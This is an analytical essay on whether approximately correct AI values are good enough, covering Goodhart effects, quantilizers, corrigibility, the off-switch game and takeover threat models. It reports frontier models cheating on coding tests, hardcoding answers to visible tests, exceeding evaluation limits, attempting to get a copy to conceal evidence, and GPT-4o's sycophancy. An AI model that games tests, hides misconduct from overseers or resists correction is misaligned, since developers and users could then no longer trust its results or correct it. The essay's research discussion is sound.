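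The optimization is also very weak compared with what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers makes any given answer at most 60,000 times as likely, so an answer the language model would write once in a trillion attempts still almost never appears. Reinforcement learning can optimize more strongly, but the language models in these experiments only wrote text for a score. They could not acquire resources or change what their judges saw.

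Both of the 2022 formulas imply that the gold score falls without limit as *d* grows, but the researchers fitted them to a limited range of *d*, so this is not evidence of unlimited harm. A gold score below zero means only that the answers are worse than the original model's. The researchers also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a score.

### Cheating by frontier models

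Recent models look for ways to manipulate their scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing the task as intended. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where developers often train models to write programs that pass automatic tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

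| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating raised the estimate more than twentyfold, so anyone who judged the model only by whether it passed would have greatly overestimated its ability. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change METR's conclusions.

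Other models cheat too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their systems, found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, after removing every copy of the solutions from the test environment. Nearly all the models still searched for the solutions, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to training in environments where such searches had succeeded. Some of the actions Gui counts, such as listing the installed software, can have innocent purposes, so the count may include some honest work.

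A model has more to gain from cheating on hard tasks, because honest work is less likely to earn the reward. Grace's critics predicted something similar for an AI asked to do things nobody has managed. But a coding test is a crude proxy that a programmer wrote, not a set of values learned from a vast human record. These results are therefore better evidence about what developers currently reward than about how accurate learned values would be.

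*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a proxy and a goal more directly. It gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small data parser to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests of each individual feature, but not tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the project, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. In the largest projects the difference reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

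Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest still had one. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it surely reflects honest failure. One agent plainly cheated by writing 2,900 lines of code that stored answers to the visible tests instead of doing the work. An agent that builds working parts but cannot make them work together has only done a poor job. Pass rates do not distinguish the two cases, and greater skill should reduce honest failures even if it does not weaken the motive to cheat.

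### Models that rarely cheat

In some tests, most models rarely cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9 percent. The two Claude models also completed more than 85 percent of the tasks, so inaction doesn't explain their zero rates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is unusual because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate good answers. Its high rate fits the view that harder optimization with fewer human examples does more harm, but models from different companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish that.

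Developers have trained widely used assistants against learned reward models for years, and this has mostly made the assistants better, although OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users. On the 2022 curves, a developer who stops anywhere before the peak, or a little past it, does better than with no optimization. So approximate proxies are good enough for much ordinary work at the optimization strength developers now use.

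Developers have also reduced cheating from one model to the next. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. Impossible problems are a severe test, since a model can pass only by cheating, but the instruction is a weak safeguard if a model still cheats on one problem in five.

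OpenAI claims a larger improvement. After its agents went beyond the limits of an evaluation, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would do the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in its public release, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took these measurements of its own product, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

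A low rate of observed cheating could mean that a model has better motives or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning; such training would have pushed it to hide its intentions. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, especially since OpenAI's incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Telling better motives from better concealment would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in an ordinary pre-release test.

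## Whether capable AIs would optimize that hard

The bleak argument requires much stronger optimization than the language model experiments used. Carlsmith separates the claim that value is fragile under extreme optimization from the claim that superintelligent AIs will optimize that hard. The second is an empirical claim about real agents, and no theorem about flawed proxies can establish it.

How hard an AI must optimize to do great harm depends on its goal. An AI that wanted only paperclips would produce little that people value even if it optimized weakly. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness would mostly act as a helpful AI does, and would behave much worse only if it searched far enough to find options where its idea conflicts with the usual one. Approximately correct values are much more like this second goal, so the strength of the search matters a great deal.

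### What the paperclip maximizer assumes

The familiar example of the paperclip maximizer assumes that an AI is not only intelligent but also values resources linearly, so that the thousandth galaxy of paperclips is worth as much to it as the first. Suppose instead that an AI gets 99 percent of its maximum possible utility from a modest amount of resources, and needs the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. If people let it keep the modest amount, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, then it should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. Under the same conditions, an AI that values resources linearly, and whose modest share is a billionth of what it could seize, should try if its chance is above one in a billion.

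The paperclip maximizer also cares about the distant future as much as the present. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to improve their chess. Her critics answer that goals spanning a few years would be dangerous enough, because they think a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world in less than a year.

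The paperclip maximizer has a single goal and judges everything by outcomes, whereas people have many motives, some of which rule out certain actions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mixture of motives offers no protection. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so it could always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

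Carlsmith replies that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that AIs will have so many different preferences. Even if AIs do, an open-ended preference gives them only some reason to take over, which a dislike of the necessary methods or of the consequences of failing could outweigh. The AI that needs the galaxies for its last 1 percent has an open-ended preference, yet it would leave people in charge unless it was almost certain to win. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works if taking over has no downside for the AI, which Carlsmith thinks is a poor assumption for AIs of intermediate ability.

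### Pseudo-agents

A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that affects its goal. Grace illustrates this with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people will still conflict if each project might fail for lack of energy.

Grace calls machines that push toward a goal without being maximizers "pseudo-agents". Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent, including people. Pseudo-agents differ in degree. An ordinary thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A machine much further along this scale might buy research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

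Grace thinks many useful systems could stay near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. For example, a machine might tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would tidy reliably without looking for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself. Grace also imagines an AI that forecasts sales and plans strategy to make Walmart profitable. It doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its designers gave it the habits of a business planner.

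Buyers want an AI that can work out its own strategy, which favors systems closer to maximizers. But if such systems do damage whenever their users describe a goal imperfectly, buyers also have a reason to want something milder. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, Grace expects the market to favor more agency than is good for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of agency.

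Some researchers expect AIs to turn themselves into maximizers anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure toward consistency but doubts that each repair would help. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the trouble with pears and decides to value them the same as oranges, but its preferences still run in a circle. Carlsmith adds that it matters how much an agent loses this way. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from removing small inconsistencies in their preferences.

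Grace's critics call a system goal-directed if it brings about some outcome fairly reliably, whatever its inner design. They agree that an AI could drive a car without being dangerous. But they argue that unsolved problems require new methods, which applies to a collection of rules as much as to a maximizer. They expect most of those methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They apply the same reasoning to an AI that only suggests plans for people to carry out, because the people and the AI together form a goal-directed system.

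This reply shows that a tidying machine built from fixed rules could not do everything people will want from AI, but not that difficult goals require a search over every kind of action. A program that examines a trillion molecules optimizes very strongly, but none of its options is a plan to manipulate anyone. The critics' case is better for goals that involve outwitting people. Their main example is preventing everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and they acknowledge that their view of how difficult this would be rests on "fuzzy intuitions" for now.

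### Values that nobody maximizes

One alignment researcher argues that a value is a collection of influences on a person's decisions rather than a score. Someone who values candy may reach for it on sight, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. They would still value candy in the normal way if they stopped salivating. On this view, nothing in their brain ranks every possible world by its candy, so there is nothing to maximize. A search for whatever most excites the relevant brain circuits would probably find some bizarre stimulus instead of a future full of candy.

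The researcher compares a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work with a child who cares about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for plans that fool his mother, so her ratings have to be right about every plan he can imagine. The second child isn't trying to get a high rating, so he has no reason to look for her mistakes.

An agent that can think about its own thinking would also try to protect its values. Suppose an AI that values diamonds could simulate a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it that a worthless plan would produce diamonds. The AI can predict that running the simulation will leave it with fewer diamonds, so it doesn't run the simulation. It will still make ordinary mistakes, like a scientist who passes over the best of three projects because of a bad mood. But it compares few plans and does not search for the ones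 it misjudges most.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that having values means searching all possible worlds for the highest score. But an AI's reflection protects its own values, which may differ from human ones. If training has taught an AI to value rooms that *look* as if they contain a diamond, putting a photograph in front of the camera is not a mistake by the AI's standards, and thinking harder would make it better at tampering.

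Critics object more broadly that the danger comes from the world, not from any particular way of searching it. Yudkowsky observes that if killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, any sufficiently effective search for paperclips can find that plan. Another critic agrees that training selects the minds that make plans, not the plans themselves, but adds that it favors minds whose plans succeed. These objections are convincing for an AI that wants only paperclips, but an AI that also cares about the programmers, even imperfectly, has a reason to reject the plan after finding it.

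### Quantilizers

Developers might also limit an AI's search by design. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for an agent that needs a score, a fraction *q* and a base distribution. The base distribution gives the probability of each action in ordinary behavior, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer works as follows:

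1. It ranks the actions by their expected score.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the ranking until their base probabilities add up to *q*.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates ordinary behavior. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have some chance of occurring in ordinary behavior.

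Taylor proved a limit on the harm it can do. Let D(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer never takes actions below the cutoff. The remaining base probabilities add up to *q*, so dividing each by *q* makes them add up to 1. An action at the cutoff may get a little less. Every action therefore satisfies

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*.

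Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a* that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under D.

The expected hidden harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of actions is thus at most ten times that of ordinary behavior, and for one that picks from the top 1 percent it is at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

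In the earlier example of a million plans, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent picks from the top 10,000, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the disastrous plan that a maximizer always chooses. The expected true value of its pick is about 89.5, close to the 90 of the best ordinary plan.

*When to use quantilization* explains why no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as usual, all the hidden harm might come from that action. Many developers maximize the sum of a score and a bonus for resembling human behavior. Unlike quantilization, this tends to settle on a single action, so the possible loss has no limit.

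### The price of safety

The same limit that applies to a quantilizer's harm also applies to its success. If ordinary behavior achieves a goal with probability *p*, a quantilizer achieves it with probability at most *p*/*q*. Suppose one in a billion ordinary attempts would cure some disease. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent then has at most a one in ten million chance of curing it. To have an even chance, it would need a *q* of at most two in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow at least 500 million times the ordinary amount of harm. Quantilization worked well in the million-plans example because thousands of ordinary plans were nearly as good as the best one.

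*Embedded Agency* describes the acceptable level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimizer that must describe its plan in about log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is fewer than seven bits for the top 1 percent. The critic concluded that quantilization was a failure because it amounted to restricting an AI's output, an approach MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

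The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. With *q* at 10 percent, each choice can make an action ten times as likely, so ten independent choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. A sequence of individually harmless steps might still be harmful. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing an entire plan at once avoids the multiplication but requires a base distribution over entire plans.

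People's ordinary actions are a natural choice for a trustworthy base distribution, but they include mistakes that could be very harmful at a hundred times the normal rate. The guarantee also assumes that an action can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Rare actions with enormous hidden benefits could offset others with enormous hidden harms, and a quantilizer might remove the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. *When to use quantilization* doubts that the assumption fits fully general tasks, where an action's distant effects could be huge in either direction. It is more hopeful about tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough.

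Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, so an agent trained on the score leaned until it fell over. In another, an agent playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. Quantilizers got higher true scores than the agents trained to maximize the flawed scores. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task with *q* at 1 percent, and they did slightly worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

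Taylor's guarantee applied only to the pinball task, so the results did not follow the theory closely. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples of human play, not the full base distribution. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 1 percent was about four games.

A quantilizer might also stop quantilizing. MIRI argues that an agent content with any good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, whereas a quantilizer would rarely do so if its base distribution gave this a low probability. But programmers routinely write optimizing software, so a base distribution drawn from programmers might not give it a low probability. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends formal results about power-seeking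 from maximizers to quantilizers, but its quantilizers give every option the same base probability, so they lack the protection of a base distribution in which seizing power is rare.

Training quantilizers is also an open problem, according to a proponent of training AIs to avoid risk, who took part in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. A developer could imitate a quantilizer by having a language model write a thousand plans and choosing at random among the ten best. That would limit harm only relative to the model's usual plans, and long tasks would still require many choices in a row.

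### Keeping to the tested range

Another reason for restraint is doubt about U itself. One alignment researcher argues that people don't have a set of true values that a measurement could get wrong. Working out a person's values requires choices, such as how to handle it when the person says different things on different days. The result is a model of the person, and other reasonable choices would lead to other models.

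Scientists and engineers don't trust a model outside the range where they have tested it, and a reader who agreed argued that an AI should treat models of human values the same way. Such an AI could work hard to reduce hospital waiting times, where people's reactions are well known, but it would need further evidence before filling a galaxy with some new kind of mind, even if its model gave that a high score.

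This policy directly addresses extremal Goodhart, since the worst overestimates tend to lie outside the tested range. But it requires the AI to know where that range ends. If someone has faked the camera images, an AI that relies on the cameras will see a familiar world even though it is outside the range. The more slowly an AI extends the range, the more its owners may be tempted to replace it with one that takes more risks.

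### Motives to reject actions

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous under extreme optimization. He also thinks it quite plausible that current training methods give AIs somewhat alien motives. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely, and he argues that this depends mainly on the AIs being motivated to reject rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but says he was speaking only for himself.

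The motives Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes. An AI that is honest in this way refuses to lie, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that instead tried to minimize the number of lies in the world might want power over everybody who could tell one. Carlsmith thinks that even an AI with perfect long-term values could have reason to take over, since it could then bring about a better future than people would.

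He expects these motives to tolerate more error than long-term goals do. Recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less accurate idea of cats than creating the most catlike image possible. A rule against lying is more like recognition, because it filters out unacceptable actions and leaves other motives to choose among the rest. Suppose an AI learns a concept, "schmonesty", that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. The AI might still reject every lie that matters in practice, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples and both deserve trust. Schmonesty's errors also need not favor a takeover, whereas almost any long-term goal gives an AI some reason to seek power.

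Carlsmith considers several objections to his own proposal. One is that an AI that wants some result but may not lie will look for a way to get it without lying, and that way may be just as harmful. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Suppose the AI's motives have a 1 percent chance of wrongly allowing any given rogue plan, independently of the others. If the AI has five rogue plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5 percent. If it has a thousand, the chance is over 99.99 percent. A filter can therefore fail under a strong enough search in much the same way as a score. Carlsmith partly accepts this, which is why he also wants developers to limit the rogue options an AI has.

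A second problem is how strong to make the AI's motive not to lie. If it is too weak, the AI will lie when the stakes are high enough, but if it is absolute, the AI may worry so much about the slightest risk of lying that it is no longer useful. The motive could also stop applying properly if the AI came to understand the world in new terms that its old concept of lying didn't fit. And advanced minds might generally tend to want autonomy, in which case developers would always be working against that tendency.

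Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that greater abilities take an AI far from its training applies to these motives too. Carlsmith considers such a leap plausible but thinks developers could avoid it by increasing an AI's abilities only in settings without dangerous options, then testing it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He observes that pessimists have argued that value is fragile but have not similarly argued that small errors in these action-level motives lead to catastrophe. That is a fair complaint, though such an argument might resemble the calculation above. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs smarter than people.

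### Training for long tasks

Developers might deliberately create ambitious AIs, because customers want systems that pursue results over months or years. Carlsmith takes this more seriously than any other reason to expect AIs with long-term goals. But he sees no strong commercial demand for an AI that cares about all future galaxies. An AI might also pursue a ten-year goal only because it is following instructions, while another copy of the same model does something else. For some work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behavior, developers could use systems with only short-term goals.

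Researchers disagree about what long tasks do to an AI's reasoning. In one online debate, a participant contrasted two programming agents. The first searches for actions that maximize the chance that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world would help. The second has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. Like most people, it can follow the argument for taking over the world without being moved by it. The participant thought that today's language models mostly resemble the second agent, and noted that human experts often see the right move without calculating its consequences. But people could not have reached the Moon on habit alone, so long projects may require more of the first kind of reasoning.

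An opponent replied that reasoning from consequences is too effective to leave out. Either an AI without it would be too weak to do what people want, or somebody would build a stronger AI that had it. The opponent thought the best evidence came from fierce competition with few limits on time or resources, where habits that work in an established field are not enough. This is mainly a prediction about where competition will lead, and it could be right even if every current model acts from habit.

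The cheating that METR and Gui measured in 2026 fits both accounts. The models might treat a passing result as a goal and look for any way to reach it, or, as Gui suggests, they might be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. Researchers could test this by putting models in environments where none of the tricks from training work. A goal-directed model should then invent new tricks, while a habit should fail or fade. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test, which suggests that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

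Carlsmith thinks that when current AIs have gone rogue, it has mostly been for recognizable reasons, such as finishing the task, and not to bring about some strange long-term future. An AI that will do almost anything to finish a programming job can cause real trouble, but it has no further use for power once the job is done. That limit would matter less for a long job, such as running a company for twenty years.

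## Whether mistakes would be corrected in time

A flawed AI does limited harm if people notice its mistakes and fix them while they still can. Grace rested much of her hope on this in her 2019 post. She agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem if one AI suddenly took over the world. But AI might instead gradually become a large part of the world's systems, while people kept the ability to modify it, change what it does and build replacements. She argued that the outcome would then depend on how forcefully AI's errors push the future off course compared with how forcefully people can correct them. In the longer run, people would also have to correct the errors at a deep level before AI came to control most decisions. She called these empirical questions about the size of different effects, and said she had seen little analysis of them.

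### Drift against correction

Grace pointed out that societies already face this problem. Corporations, political processes and some individuals pursue goals that conflict with broad human values, while laws and social pressure restrain them. She found this "already pretty alarming", but did not think it obvious that imperfect AI would make things worse, and thought AI might even help correct the problem. A commenter replied that today's bad actors do limited damage mainly because others have similar power, and that no government, for example, has managed to eliminate dissent. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined would not face that check, even if it had gained power slowly through steps that each seemed worthwhile.

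Whether people correct mistakes in time depends partly on how fast AI's influence grows. Suppose AI systems push the world two points off course every year, and people then correct half of the accumulated error. The remaining error levels off at two points. If the yearly push instead doubles each year as AI gains influence, the remaining error soon doubles every year too. If people corrected 90 percent of the error each year instead of half, it would reach the same level less than three years later. To hold the error roughly steady, they would have to halve the uncorrected share each year.

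People's ability to correct mistakes might improve quickly enough. They will learn from experience with AI, and they can use some AI systems to watch others. Grace's critics expected AI to advance much faster than people's skill at managing it, so in their view a lot depends on whether the AI systems doing the watching can be trusted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating the proxy similarly implies that a human can keep a faster robot on course only by updating the proxy more often.

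The arithmetic also holds only if people can see the error. The critics described two ways correction could fail even if nobody knowingly releases a harmful system. In one, people still own the economy on paper, but it gradually becomes harder for them to get what they want from it, and they may not notice for a while. In the other, the methods for controlling AI work well up to some level of ability and then fail abruptly, with no time for another attempt.

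### Values that keep learning

The more hopeful commenter in the dispute over measuring closeness worried about an AI whose values stayed fixed as it became more capable, but he did not think disaster was certain even then. He argued that people's values also differ, and that making one person far more capable would not obviously doom another, though it would not obviously be safe either.

Suppose an AI that plans towns becomes able to design floating cities. With frozen values, it would judge them by what people thought of streets and suburbs. If it kept learning, it could build one small floating district, find out that the residents hated it, and lower its score for other floating designs. As it became able to build new kinds of places, it would also get new evidence about what people want in them.

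Mistakes would be corrected in time only if the AI extended its powers in steps small enough for evidence to arrive between them, and if that evidence was good. Residents can report that a district is noisy, but not a danger nobody has told them about. An AI that learned from their satisfaction would then become more confident in its mistake.

### Forecasts and guarantees

The more skeptical commenter objected instead that believing an AI's values are probably close enough is useless for safety if nobody can verify it. Without asking for mathematical proof, he compared AI safety to building the world's largest bridge, where an engineer would insist on simulations. A simulation relies on well-understood physics, he argued, whereas extrapolating from smaller bridges assumes that nothing important changes with size.

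The hopeful commenter replied that he was predicting what would happen, not saying what anyone could guarantee, and he thought Grace's post was also about what would happen. Predictions help people decide which problems to work on, even if they would not satisfy a safety engineer. Another participant added that verification is only a means to a good outcome, so anything else that makes one more likely is also worth having.

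Both positions are reasonable because they concern different decisions. A philanthropist choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs a forecast, while a company about to give an AI control of a power grid needs something closer to the engineer's simulation. The company needs less assurance if it could undo the decision. The bridge is a pessimistic comparison because a collapse with people on it can't be undone. For a system that people can switch off, a forecast and careful monitoring may be enough.

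A forecast of success is also less likely to hold for many generations of AI than for one. Suppose each new generation has a 95 percent chance of having values close enough to human values, and a failure would be permanent. If the chances are independent, the probability that ten generations in a row succeed is only about 60 percent.

### Asking before irreversible steps

A third commenter on the 2019 post suggested that an AI might protect people's ability to correct it. If it understood and respected the human desire for autonomy and control enough, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct its course later, even if it had become powerful very quickly, so its other values could be somewhat wrong without ruining the future.

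Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction in this way. By default, an AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason not to accept correction, even if it understands that its makers specified the wrong goal. Once they change the goal, it will stop working toward the old one, so the change looks like a loss by its current standard.

One objection is that the AI's respect for human control is also learned only approximately. It might learn to get people's approval, and describe its plans in whatever way makes approval most likely. Or it might ask before deleting a file but not before gradually making a whole region dependent on a system that only it can operate, because its training examples of irreversible acts were all small and sudden.

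A supporter could answer that errors in this value tend to correct themselves, because an AI that mostly respects human control will let people improve its understanding of control. An AI that slightly misjudges justice has no such tendency. This answer works if the AI reports its doubts and lets its makers change it. It fails if the error affects those habits, since people would be relying on them to find and fix the error.

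Wilbin summarizes an interview in which Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues that adding corrigibility to a goal such as curing cancer is fragile, because the main goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. Harms proposes training an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. That would remove the conflict between goals, but the AI would still have to learn what corrigibility means.

Developers already ask for a modest version of this behavior. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. A model that followed these instructions would still decide for itself which actions are irreversible.

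### Uncertainty about the objective

An AI might also accept correction because it is unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analyzed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot has a plan worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

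Carrying out the plan has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth zero. If the robot lets the person decide, the person allows the plan only when U is positive, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's gain from leaving the decision to the person is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. No one has to program the robot to accept the off switch. It wants what is good for the person, and the person has information that it lacks.

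Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is good and −30 if it is bad. The last column of the table drops the assumption that the person always judges correctly and gives the person's error rate above which the robot does better by not asking.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
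| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot thus has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. A robot that is 99 percent sure will override a person who makes the wrong decision one time in twenty. This is fine if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that has learned the wrong values from a lot of data may be just as confident.

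The effect can also disappear while the robot is still uncertain, because the robot stays open to correction only if it expects people to know something it doesn't. Suppose it has studied people so thoroughly that it can predict every answer they would give. It may still think there is a 20 percent chance that the plan is bad, but asking would tell it nothing new, so it gains nothing by waiting. The same happens if the person would approve the plan either way because the cameras show a false picture. Asking is then worth 2 in the first row of the table, the same as acting at once.

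Correction also works only if the possibilities a robot considers include what people actually value. If it is certain that people value either output or leisure, no amount of correction will teach it that they value wilderness. It will interpret their complaints about a felled forest as evidence about output or leisure, or as mistakes.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the score that developers write. The robot treats the score as evidence about what the developers wanted, given the situations they had in mind, instead of taking it literally. It assumes that the developers were more likely to choose a score if it would have produced more true value in those situations.

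In one example, developers design a score for a robot that travels over grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The score does not penalize lava, but the original setting had none, so every possible value for lava explains the developers' choice of score equally well. The robot is therefore uncertain how the developers value lava. If it also gives extra weight to bad possibilities when it plans, it goes around the lava.

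Both parts are necessary. A robot that thought lava equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 and took the average would value it at zero and might walk in. But a cautious robot will also avoid new things that are harmless or good. The method also relies on the robot noticing that something is new. If lava had been present in the original setting and the developers had overlooked it, the robot might take the missing penalty as a sign that they did not mind lava. The robot would also see nothing unfamiliar in a faked camera image of a safe room.

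### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

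The update then generally did well on standard tests of ability and behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

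Once the model was public, OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, in about five days. The release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This partly supports Grace's picture. The flattery was crude enough for ordinary users to recognize, and OpenAI could reverse the error because it controlled every copy in ChatGPT and still had the old version. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and restoring the old model could not undo advice some of them had already taken.

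The failed checks are more worrying than the delay. The new training signal and the trial with a small group of users both measured whether users approved of an answer, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that approval was the wrong target. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes flattery of this kind as exploiting quirks in human evaluators "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses." Milder flattery that users enjoyed and never complained about might have lasted much longer. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the model change over time. A person may need months to discover that a chatbot's encouragement was bad for them.

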